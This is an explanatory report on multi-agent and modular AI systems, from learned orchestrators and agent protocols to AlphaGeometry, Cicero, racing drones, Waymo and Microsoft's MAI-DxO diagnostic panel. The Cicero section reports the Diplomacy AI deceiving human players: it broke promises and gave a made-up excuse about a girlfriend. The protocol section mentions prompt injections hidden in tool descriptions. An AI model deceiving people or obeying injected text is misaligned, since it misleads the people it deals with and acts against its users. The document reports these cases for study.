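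An orchestrator that calls one worker at a time misses the chance to run independent subtasks in parallel. *E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained an orchestrator to set an intermediate goal, or milestone, and write a plan showing which subtasks depend on others. Software runs every subtask whose inputs are ready, and the orchestrator uses the combined results to choose the next milestone. Between 17% and 40% of its calls ran in parallel, compared with none for the rival systems tested.

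During training, E³-Orch returns to a decision in the middle of an attempt, keeps everything before it, makes the decision again and reruns everything after it. Because the branches share a history, comparing them gives better evidence of that decision's effect than comparing whole attempts. If two whole attempts differ in twenty decisions and only one succeeds, it is hard to tell which decision mattered.

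The orchestrator earns separate rewards for success, for costing less than the alternative branches, and for producing a plan that software can run. The reward for success also depends on how much evidence there is. A decision followed by success in its only run earns 0.83, one followed by success in all four of its runs earns 0.996, and one with no successes earns 0.5. When Liu and colleagues removed the cost reward, accuracy fell only slightly, but token costs rose by between 24% and 82%.

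E³-Orch beat the next best system by 0.7 to 3.8 points on all seven tests, both with small Qwen models as workers and with GPT-5-mini. Its workers appeared under anonymous profiles that listed their abilities and prices, so it could not favour familiar names. During training it learned to send the cheaper worker more of the mathematics (from 59% to 75%) and less of the work on simulated household tasks (from 55% to 32%). Liu and colleagues also name commercial systems that coordinate agents adaptively, including Claude Code's agent teams and Kimi K2.5's Agent Swarm.

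#### Sakana AI's models that coordinate other models

Sakana AI's researchers have trained orchestrators that also control which parts of one another's work the workers can see. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model, the Conductor, to write a complete plan as three lists: the subtasks, the model assigned to each, and the earlier results that each model may read. For one programming problem, the Conductor asked one model to devise an algorithm and another to turn it into code. During training, a plan earned 0 if software could not read it, 0.5 if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if it led to a right answer. After training on 960 problems, the Conductor averaged 77.3% over seven tests, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, the best model it could call.

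In *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the coordinator picks a model and a role at each turn. A thinker advises on strategy, a worker makes progress on the solution, and a verifier checks it. The job ends when a verifier accepts the solution. According to Sakana AI's *Trinity*, the system beat every model in its pool on average across four tests it had not trained for.

Fugu Ultra, the slower and stronger of the two systems that Sakana AI released in June 2026, extends the Conductor to long jobs that use tools. During development, the engineers found that once the first agent had acted, the others followed its path and added little, a problem they call orchestration collapse. Fugu Ultra therefore hides each agent's actions from the others within a plan, unless the plan grants access. This preserves some of the agents' independence, which makes a second attempt more useful.

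Sakana AI reports that Fugu Ultra scored 73.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, 4.5 points above the best model in its pool. It led by 0.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam and scored 1.2 points below GPT-5.5 on a test of finding details in long texts. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) reports that the September version came first or joint first on five of eight tests, one of them the company's own, without calling Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. A companion system, Fugu Max, uses a larger pool of open and specialised models to keep costs down.

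Customers see very little of this coordination. According to Sakana AI's launch announcement for *Sakana Fugu*, they send requests to what looks like a single model, while selection, delegation and checking happen inside it. They can exclude particular models from the faster system's pool. According to the *Sakana Fugu* code repository, the company keeps updating the pool and retraining the coordinators. A customer may therefore be using different components a few months after testing the product.

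### Panels, shared workspaces and markets

A system can also work without a central model directing the others. In a debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The panel of doctors in MAI-DxO is arranged this way.

Liu and colleagues compared E³-Orch with other systems, including debate. Debate scored below Reflexion, in which a single agent reviews its failed attempts and tries again, on all three mathematics tests. With GPT-5-mini on the 2024 questions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, debate scored 58% and Reflexion 61%. Debate did better than Reflexion on household tasks, online shopping and research questions. The systems used the same models and tools but different numbers of tokens, so debate's advantage on these tasks may partly reflect extra computation.

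In a shared workspace, components communicate by reading and writing a common record, which engineers call a blackboard. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used one in the 1970s for Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system. Some components proposed syllables, others words that fitted the syllables, and others phrases. The system could also use a guess about a phrase to reconsider a doubtful word, which a one-way chain can't do. Hearsay-II had no central planner, but a central scheduler still decided which component ran next.

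Markets allocate work through offers. In the contract net, which the computer scientist Reid Smith described in 1980, a component announces a job, others bid for it, and the first component picks a winner. This suits systems whose members come and go, because no component needs a current list of which others are free. It also relies on honest and accurate bids, and a language model whose bids overstate its ability would win work it can't do. An observer who reads every bid may still struggle to explain the final result, because no component had a plan for the whole job.

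### Connecting parts that different people built

All these arrangements need components that can exchange messages. If ten applications each need to reach twenty tools, connecting them separately would take 200 pieces of software, one for each pair. With a shared protocol, 30 are enough, one for each application and one for each tool.

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 to connect models with tools and data. The owner of a tool runs a program called a server, which lists each tool's name, description and required inputs. An application gives this list to its model. When the model chooses a tool, the application sends the request to the server and passes the result back to the model. ToolOrchestra describes its tools in much the same way, but a shared protocol lets different people build the tools and the application without having to coordinate. The tool can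 itself be a narrow model, such as a speech recogniser. Every request goes through the application, so the application can log it or ask a person for permission first.

Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in April 2025 and later handed to the Linux Foundation, connects agents to each other. An agent publishes a card that lists its skills, its address and how callers must identify themselves. Another agent can then send it a job and follow the job's status, such as in progress, waiting for more information or complete. The agent doing the job can ask questions as it works, and returns its results as text, files or structured data.

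The agent that does the work doesn't have to reveal its model, tools or reasoning, so companies can connect their agents without exposing how those agents work. But a person on the calling side sees only the messages, the status and the result, and can't tell how many models were used.

A shared format lets software read a message but doesn't guarantee that the message is true. An agent's card can overstate its skills, and a malicious server can hide a prompt injection in a tool's description, which the model reads before it calls any tool.

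## Which systems of separately trained specialists have outperformed people?

Systems of separately trained specialists have beaten strong human competitors at olympiad geometry, the negotiation game Diplomacy and drone racing, and Waymo's driverless taxis crash less often than human drivers. The original geometry, Diplomacy and racing results date from 2022 to 2024, which is old for this field. In racing and driving, engineers have since merged some of the specialists into larger networks.

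### AlphaGeometry: a language model and a geometry engine

Solving a hard geometry problem often requires adding a point to the diagram. Deriving new facts from known ones using the rules of geometry is mechanical, but choosing which point to add is hard because there are infinitely many options and few of them help.

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, divides the work of proving geometry theorems between a symbolic engine and a language model. The engine applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra until it has derived every fact it can. If those facts don't include the statement to be proved, the language model proposes one new point and the engine runs again. For example, to prove that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C, the language model can propose D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then derive that the angles at B and C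 are equal, because triangles ABD and ACD have matching sides.

The language model passes the engine one line in a formal language, such as an instruction to construct X so that ABCX is a parallelogram. The engine carries out every deduction, so a useless point from the language model wastes time but doesn't make the proof wrong.

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the engine also produced the language model's training data. The researchers ran the engine on nearly a billion random sets of starting facts and worked backwards from what it derived, which gave 100 million theorems with proofs. They trained the language model on all of these, then again on the nine million whose proofs needed an added point. They tested the system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils,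 and removed parts of the system to measure their effect.

| System | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with points from hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry without the first stage of training | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without the second stage of training | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
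| Average gold medallist | 25.9 |

The human figure is an estimate. Trinh and colleagues converted contestants' marks into fractions of a problem, so four marks out of seven counted as 0.57, while AlphaGeometry received either full credit or none. Contestants also read the problems in ordinary language, whereas the researchers translated them for AlphaGeometry and left out the quarter of geometry problems that the system's language could not express.

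#### Did it need the language model?

In the table, the language model seems to account for 11 of the 25 solutions. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, tested this by building a similar engine and adding points at random. It solved 25 of the 30 problems. When the program favoured promising points, such as places where three or more lines meet, it solved 28. It used no neural network and made up to 4,096 attempts per problem.

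Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs, which assumed without justification that three points lay on a line. That reduces AlphaGeometry's score to 24. An exact engine can therefore still produce invalid proofs if the code that implements its rules is wrong.

Their engine ran about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of the language model. But it shows that a fast engine and many guesses that each took little compute were enough for most of these problems. On a larger set of 409 problems, with similar numbers of attempts, AlphaGeometry solved 43%, random points 50% and favoured points 64%. Neither AlphaGeometry nor random points solved any of the hardest 22 problems, and favoured points solved only two, even with four times as many attempts.

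*Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) combined AlphaGeometry with another kind of specialist, an algebraic method from the 1970s that turns a diagram into equations. Together they solved 27 of the 30 problems, because the algebraic method solved some that AlphaGeometry could not.

#### AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof

AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of 50 problems in a wider set, compared with 40.9 for the average gold medallist and 16 for its engine alone, according to Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*. The set covers all the olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, including six that the system's language could not express.

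In the first version, the language model received only the problem and the points added so far. In the second, it also receives what the engine has proved, what the engine could prove if the goal were true, and what appears true from measuring the diagram. Comparing these lists helps the model propose a point that lets the engine prove the goal. The second version also runs several searches in parallel, which share the facts they prove.

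Repeated attempts still matter a great deal. On 26 problems that needed added points, a language model solved two when limited to its most likely suggestion and nine when allowed 32 varied suggestions. The full system's much larger search solved most of the rest.

DeepMind tested two systems on the new problems set for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof solved three of the other five. In AlphaProof, a neural network suggests steps in a proof, a search program explores them, and Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, verifies each step. Together, the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Only five human contestants solved the hardest of the three problems that AlphaProof solved, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*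 (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025).

The systems had help and far more time than the human contestants. Experts translated AlphaProof's problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, the general model Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. Each of AlphaProof's successful proofs took two to three days, during which it trained on variations of the problem.

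That practice raised the share of past olympiad problems outside geometry that AlphaProof solved from 44% to 58%. It also raised the computing used from 12 hours on one of Google's AI chips to an average of 500 chip-days per problem. Since 2025, systems built on general language models have reached gold-medal scores at the olympiad while working in ordinary language.

### Cicero: a planner that negotiates through a language model

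In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and they can break their promises. A program therefore has to judge what the other players will do as well as find good moves.

Meta's research team described Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022). Its planner predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation, then looked for a good response. The planner stayed fairly close to how people play, because a plan that relies on strange behaviour from allies usually fails.

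The planner passed the dialogue model intended moves for Cicero and for the player it was addressing. The dialogue model, with 2.7 billion parameters, generated a message to fit those moves. Other models discarded messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much. After each reply, the planner could predict everyone's moves again and change Cicero's.

Cicero played 40 anonymous online games against 82 people, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. It averaged 25.8% of the available score, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top tenth of people who had played more than one game. Its opponents ranged widely in skill, so the result doesn't show that Cicero could beat the world's best players. Those players might also make better use of longer negotiations.

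Much of Cicero's strength seems to have come from the planner. Meta also built Diplodocus, which used related planning methods to play a version of the game without messages. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. Wongkamjan and colleagues organised two dozen games between people and Cicero for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They found that Cicero consistently outplayed people but had difficulty with deception and persuasion.

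#### Was Cicero honest?

Meta's team said they had trained Cicero to be largely honest and helpful to the players it spoke to. In practice, they tied its messages to the moves it planned at the time. After Cicero promised support, the planner could still switch to a better move, breaking the promise even though the message had matched the plan when it was sent.

In *AI deception* (2024), a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, Park and colleagues disputed the description. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend that area, and reported back to Germany once England believed it. A late change of plan doesn't easily explain this case, because the agreement with Germany came first. In another game, after going offline in an outage, Cicero told a player that it had been on the phone with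 its girlfriend. The planner dealt only with moves, so it gave the dialogue model no information about the outage.

The disagreement partly depends on what honesty means. Cicero's design could make a message match the current plan, but keeping a promise requires the next plan to account for the last message. Meta could have rewarded the planner for choosing plans that kept earlier promises, though Cicero might then have scored fewer points in this game.

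In more recent work, general language models have played Diplomacy without a specially trained planner. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes software for this, but the models play against one another, so the results don't show whether they would match Cicero's record against people.

### Swift and the drone racers that followed

In drone racing, pilots steer small aircraft through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. Swift, built at the University of Zurich with researchers from Intel, was the first autonomous drone to beat champions at this. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe how its components divide the work:

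1. One program estimates the drone's motion from camera images and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation.
2. A neural network finds the corners of the gates in the images, and a map of the track turns these into an estimate of the drone's position.
3. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, uses the second estimate to correct drift in the first.
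4. A small neural network receives 31 numbers describing the drone's state, the next gate and the last command. It returns four numbers: the total thrust and the rate of turn around each of three axes.
5. Ordinary control software turns these into commands for the motors.

The human pilots sent the same four kinds of command as Swift, flew drones of the same weight, shape and power, and had a week to practise on the track. Swift won 15 of 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. An evenly matched racer would win at least that many about one time in five. Swift's speed is stronger evidence that it outperformed the pilots, because its best race time was half a second faster than any human's.

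Each side had advantages. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, and its inertial sensor measured the drone's motion, which the pilots could not feel. But the pilots' cameras delivered four times as many images per second. The pilots also coped better with changes in lighting and could keep flying after a crash, which Swift had never learned to do.

#### Training one component to expect another's errors

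Swift's control network learned to fly in simulation, where crashes did no damage. The first version took 50 minutes to train on a single workstation. But a network trained with perfect information about its position can fail when it gets imperfect estimates from a real vision system.

Kaufmann and colleagues therefore recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, using external cameras to measure the drone's true position. They modelled the errors in Swift's own estimates and added these to the simulator, along with the differences between real and simulated flight dynamics. They then trained the control network further without changing the gate detector.

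In simulated tests, all the methods could finish the track with perfect information and simplified physics. With realistic errors in either the information or the physics, Swift still finished, but none of the three rival methods completed a lap. The rivals did better when the researchers gave them the same model of perception errors, but only Swift finished reliably. How well two components work together can therefore depend on whether the second is designed to handle the first's typical errors as well as its output format. Replacing the vision system could also make the control network perform worse, even if the new system were more accurate on average.

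#### Replacing modules with one network

MonoRace, built at Delft University of Technology, replaced the last two steps in Swift's chain with a single network that commands the motors directly. The network has only three layers of 64 units and runs 500 times a second. Separate components still find the gates and estimate the drone's position.

MonoRace won a tournament against human pilots in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Unlike Swift's races, it was independently organised, and the rules banned external tracking and allowed only one camera for navigation. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) report in *MonoRace* that the drone beat three world champions in successive rounds. It finished the first two races in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, and the official results list no time for either opponent. Neither side recorded a time in the final. The fastest human time in the other races was 19.14 seconds,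 so MonoRace was clearly faster, but the knockout results are weaker evidence of how reliably either side could finish.

The researchers had several versions of the network, and the faster ones were less reliable. Hard turns also overloaded the accelerometer, producing false readings that distorted the position estimate. With one of the fast networks and the raw readings, the drone completed two of four flights. The researchers then added a component that detected the overload and substituted accelerations predicted from a model of the drone, and the drone completed all three flights that followed. The sample is small, but when they recalculated the position from the failed flights' logs with the correction, the new estimate also tracked the crashes accurately.

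*Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another separately designed system in the championship. It reached 43 km/h in the time trial, while MonoRace reached about 100 km/h on the same track. The two systems differed in much more than their controllers, so the speed gap can't be attributed to merging modules.

Researchers are also trying to remove the separate position estimate. *Demonstrating Agile Flight from Pixels without State Estimation* (2024) reports flights at up to 40 km/h, with a computer on the ground doing the calculations. SkyDreamer, built by Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025), does all the calculations on the drone and reached 21 metres a second, or about 76 km/h. One network still marks the gates in each image, and a second system turns those marks directly into motor commands. The researchers can read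 estimates of position and speed from SkyDreamer's internal state, which preserves some of the visibility that separate modules provide. They rate it only as "likely" to be at champion level because it had not raced champions.

People have won since then. In January 2026 the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat an autonomous drone from TII Racing in a best-of-nine final (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). They had won four races each when the drone hit a gate in the last one (DroneDJ, 2026). TII's drone had set the fastest autonomous lap of the event, at 12.032 seconds (Bernama, 2026, *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI*). Autonomous drones can fly a clean lap faster than champions and still lose a series of races.

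### Waymo: driving millions of miles

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Cicero played 40 games against people and Swift raced them 25 times, but Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver by the end of 2025.

Kusano and colleagues (2025) analysed the first 56.7 million of these miles, up to January 2025, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They found 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Such crashes are rare, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 39% to 99%. There were also 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer between vehicles at junctions. In December 2025 Waymo reported a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes.

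#### How researchers build the human benchmark

A fair comparison needs human driving on similar roads. Waymo's researchers start with police records of crashes in the counties where its taxis operate, and keep cars and other passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. They count vehicles in crashes, because one collision between two cars gives two drivers a crash each. Dividing by the miles that such vehicles travel gives a rate, which the researchers adjust in two ways:

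- Police never hear about many minor crashes, whereas Waymo must report even small ones to the federal safety regulator. The researchers raise the human rate for injury crashes to allow for this, using a government estimate that about a third go unreported.
- Waymo's taxis spend more time in busy city centres than the average car does, so the benchmark gives more weight to crash rates in those areas.

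Both adjustments raise the human rate and so make Waymo look better, though there are good reasons for each. The first adjustment affects the figures for serious injuries less, because police record most of those crashes. Many of the researchers work for Waymo, but the company publishes its crash data so that others can check the calculations.

Insurance claims provide a different measure because they take account of who was at fault. In 2024, Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

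These benchmarks average all human driving, including by people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat. Deaths are also too rare for a firm comparison over this distance. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

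Some faults do not show up in crash rates. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. No one had been hurt, so the fault did not affect the injury figures.

#### How modular is Waymo's system?

Self-driving cars traditionally used separate components to identify objects, predict their movements and plan a route around them. Waymo's current design is more integrated. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, which the company published in December 2025, describes a foundation model with three main parts. The first combines data from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and radar for quick reactions. The second, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. The third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate a path for the car.

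Engineers can train these parts together, using errors in the final path to correct how an earlier part processes images. The parts still pass along explicit descriptions of objects and roads, and a separate layer checks the proposed path before the car follows it. Waymo's system is therefore no longer a pure example of separately trained specialists, but it keeps some of the handoffs and checks that made the older design easier to inspect.

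Waymo has also studied a more unified approach with EMMA, a 2024 research model that used Gemini to turn camera images into driving paths. The researchers noted that it could handle only a few images at a time, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computation.

Waymo's crash record is strong evidence that its service is safer than average human driving, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from dividing the work among separately trained models. The record covers the whole service, including detailed maps and staff who can advise a car remotely in unclear situations. Waymo can't safely remove one of these from a taxi on a public road to measure its effect.

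### What the four cases share

The builders of each system could state its goal precisely, whether that was to prove a theorem, win a game, pass gates in order, or reach a destination without a crash. The systems' failures often came from things the goal left out. Swift was trained without an opponent, and collisions with the other drone caused four of its ten defeats. MonoRace had no component for detecting other drones, and it crashed into one when four autonomous drones raced together. Cicero's planner gave no weight to keeping a promise that no longer helped it win.

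The builders could also test huge numbers of attempts quickly. AlphaGeometry 2's engine usually finishes in seconds, and Swift's network trained for 100 million simulated steps. Cicero learned from simulated games, with records of human play used to keep its predictions realistic. Waymo also tests its software in simulation, but only real driving can confirm that the simulator is accurate, and this takes far longer than checking a proof.

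The components passed small, stable outputs to one another, such as a geometric construction, a list of intended moves or 31 numbers about a drone. This let engineers improve one component without redesigning the rest, as long as the next component could still use its output. When outputs are unstable, a system can fail even though all its parts are running, as in the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018.

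These examples were chosen because they succeeded, so the features they share may not explain their success. Projects with clear goals and good simulators have also failed, and single networks benefit from the same conditions. The changes in racing and driving suggest that engineers will merge components when joint training improves performance, and keep them separate where that gives engineers something they can check.

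## Can one general model in several narrow roles outperform people?

One general model playing several roles can outperform people at medical diagnosis, at least when those people are generalist doctors working through written cases. MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, has one language model play five doctors with different jobs. It diagnosed hard cases correctly more than twice as often as physicians did on the same test. Unlike AlphaGeometry or Swift, it contains no separately trained specialists, and most of its lead over physicians comes from the underlying general model.

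### How the test works

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces SDBench, a test built from 304 consecutive cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. The journal chooses difficult and instructive cases. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to low blood sugar in a newborn with a rare tumour.

In SDBench, a doctor or a model starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single final diagnosis. Many earlier benchmarks gave a model the whole case at once, often with a list of possible answers.

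OpenAI's o4-mini acts as a gatekeeper with access to the full case file, including the answer. It reveals a finding only on request, rejects vague requests and doesn't interpret results. In early trials it replied "Not Available" when the journal had not reported a test, but this hinted that the test was not relevant to the diagnosis. The researchers therefore had it make up a realistic result that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, flagged eight, and agreed that none had revealed the diagnosis.

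OpenAI's o3 acts as the judge and scores each diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the true diagnosis. In the main 2025 experiments, o3 was also the model inside MAI-DxO, so its scores might have been biased towards its own answers. But when physicians graded 112 diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from people, they disagreed with the judge on only five. In four of those, they thought the score was too strict.

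The software also estimates the medical cost of each diagnosis. It counts $300 for each visit and takes the price of each test from a US health system's 2023 price list. Running the model cost about 15 cents a case.

### Five doctors played by one model

MAI-DxO gives the model these roles:

- Dr Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
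- Dr Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that would best distinguish between those diagnoses.
- Dr Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could rule it out.
- Dr Stewardship suggests cheaper tests that would give the same information, and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

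After these roles debate, the system asks questions, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. In some versions, a budget tracker first estimates the cost of the tests, so the panel can cancel some of them.

字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese column, retells a case that Microsoft's researchers used as an example in their 2026 study. The patient had been falling repeatedly for months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 working alone focused on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and attributed the symptoms to a combination of causes. MAI-DxO, running on the same model, connected the gum and tooth problems with the patient's gastric bypass operation and a diet with very little fruit. It proposed scurvy, and a blood test for vitamin C confirmed it.

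Nerve damage could explain the falls but not the bleeding gums. Dr Challenger's role is to look for mismatches like this. The researchers also found that MAI-DxO asked more about patients' medical backgrounds before choosing tests, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026).

A 2025 case shows how this can save money. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital, asked about hand sanitiser and confirmed the diagnosis with a blood test, for $795. The researchers picked both cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often the roles make this kind of difference.

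### Results in 2025 and 2026

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The physicians used the same interface to the gatekeeper as the models, but could not look anything up. They had no time limit, though the researchers asked them to finish as many cases as possible. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, and the best physician got 41% of the cases right.

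Science published a larger study on 22 October 2026, and Microsoft AI published its announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the same day. This time the main system ran on GPT-5, and one group of physicians could use reference works and the internet. Most of the 2026 figures below come from *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the study, and the cost for GPT-5 alone comes from 字母榜.

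| Year | Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Medical cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| 2025 | o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| 2025 | MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| 2025 | MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| 2025 | Several MAI-DxO panels with o3 | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| 2026 | Physicians with references | 36.1% | $4,725 |
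| 2026 | GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| 2026 | MAI-DxO with GPT-5, on a tight budget | 79.6% | $1,303 |
| 2026 | MAI-DxO with GPT-5, on a looser budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| 2026 | MAI-DxO with GPT-5, no budget | 83.2% | $5,431 |

The 2025 physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the models' scores cover all 304. The models tended to do better on those 56 cases than on the full set, so the difference in cases does not explain the gap. The researchers kept the 56 cases aside until they had finished designing the system. Most of them appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers to those cases.

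The physicians in 2026 scored 22.3% without references and higher with them. The researchers also ran a test on 325 emergency department cases that were more typical. MAI-DxO got 80.3% of these right, and physicians got 46.8%.

IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reported that MAI-DxO costs half or a third as much as doctors. That is roughly true of the versions with a budget, but the version without one spent about $700 more per case than the physicians with references.

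### How much do the roles add?

GPT-5 alone was 42.8 percentage points ahead of the physicians with references. The five roles added 4.3 points, a little under a tenth of the final lead. In 2025 the roles added 3.3 points to o3's accuracy, a gain too small to rule out chance.

The best 2025 score came from having several complete panels work on each case separately, then having another panel choose among their diagnoses. The gain over o3 alone was statistically significant, but it combines the effect of the roles with the effect of making several attempts and keeping one.

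The roles mattered much more with some other models. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the *Science* study, gives scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026.

| Model | Alone, on the journal's cases | With the five roles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% |
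| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% |
| o3 | 78.6% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 83.2% |

The roles accounted for about two thirds of Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead over the physicians who had references. Even with the roles, it scored ten points lower than GPT-5 did without them, so switching to the stronger model would have raised the score more than adding roles did.

On the emergency cases, the roles barely changed accuracy or cost. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without them. Microsoft's researchers replied that accuracy gains naturally shrink as models approach the highest possible score, and a spokesperson added that the system is meant to improve accuracy and cost together. The researchers' point may explain part of the pattern, but GPT-5 still had room to improve, and the roles did not help it do so. With them, it scored 80.3%, about five points below GPT-5.5 alone. A more likely explanation is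 that an ordinary emergency case gives the panel fewer chances to correct a mistaken first impression.

A separate study also suggests that a general model can compete with doctors without a panel. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model in the study got 67% of emergency diagnoses right or nearly right, compared with 55% for physicians. That lead is much smaller than MAI-DxO's, but the two studies used different cases, doctors and scoring.

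The roles' clearest benefit was on the journal's cases, where they cut the cost of GPT-5's diagnoses by more than a third even without a budget. But in the 2025 study at least, the models working alone had only short instructions, which told them to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis and didn't mention cost. A single model told to watch its spending, list its three leading diagnoses and look for contrary evidence might achieve some of the same savings. Comparing MAI-DxO with a model given only short instructions therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from dividing the work and how much from better instructions.

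### Would it beat a hospital?

The physicians in both studies were generalists working alone. In practice, they would refer many of these patients to specialists or discuss them with colleagues. Nori and colleagues replied that the cases cover so much of medicine that no single doctor could be expected to master them all. They also asked whether such a broad system should be compared with one physician or a hospital team.

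For patients, the comparison with a hospital team matters more, because a team is what they would get if the first doctor could not find the answer. Doctors had already solved these cases, since the journal published a final diagnosis for each. Those doctors had far more time than the physicians in the study and had the patient in front of them. The results therefore show that MAI-DxO could be very useful to a doctor with no specialists to call on, but not that it would outperform a good hospital.

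In 2025, Nori and colleagues defended the ban on looking things up by pointing out that the journal's cases are online, so physicians could have found the answers by searching. The 2026 study largely settles the objection to the ban, because physicians remained far behind even with references.

The cases themselves are a harder problem. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), which presents a test based on real emergency visits for chest pain, points out that doctors write up published cases after they know the diagnosis, and that journals select them for their teaching value. A write-up can therefore leave out many irrelevant details that a doctor would have to sort through. None of the journal's patients turned out to be healthy, so these cases can't be used to measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and that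 the cases differ from everyday medicine.

The emergency cases partly address these criticisms. According to IT之家, they come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a collection of real hospital records. ICT&health describes them as admission records, though, so they probably include few people whom a doctor could safely have sent home. MAI-DxO also still worked only from text, so it didn't have to examine anyone, interpret a scan or deal with a confused answer.

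An average score also gives every mistake the same weight. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* notes that SDBench does not separately report missed diagnoses where a delay could be fatal. A system that correctly diagnosed more rare diseases but missed more heart attacks could still score higher overall.

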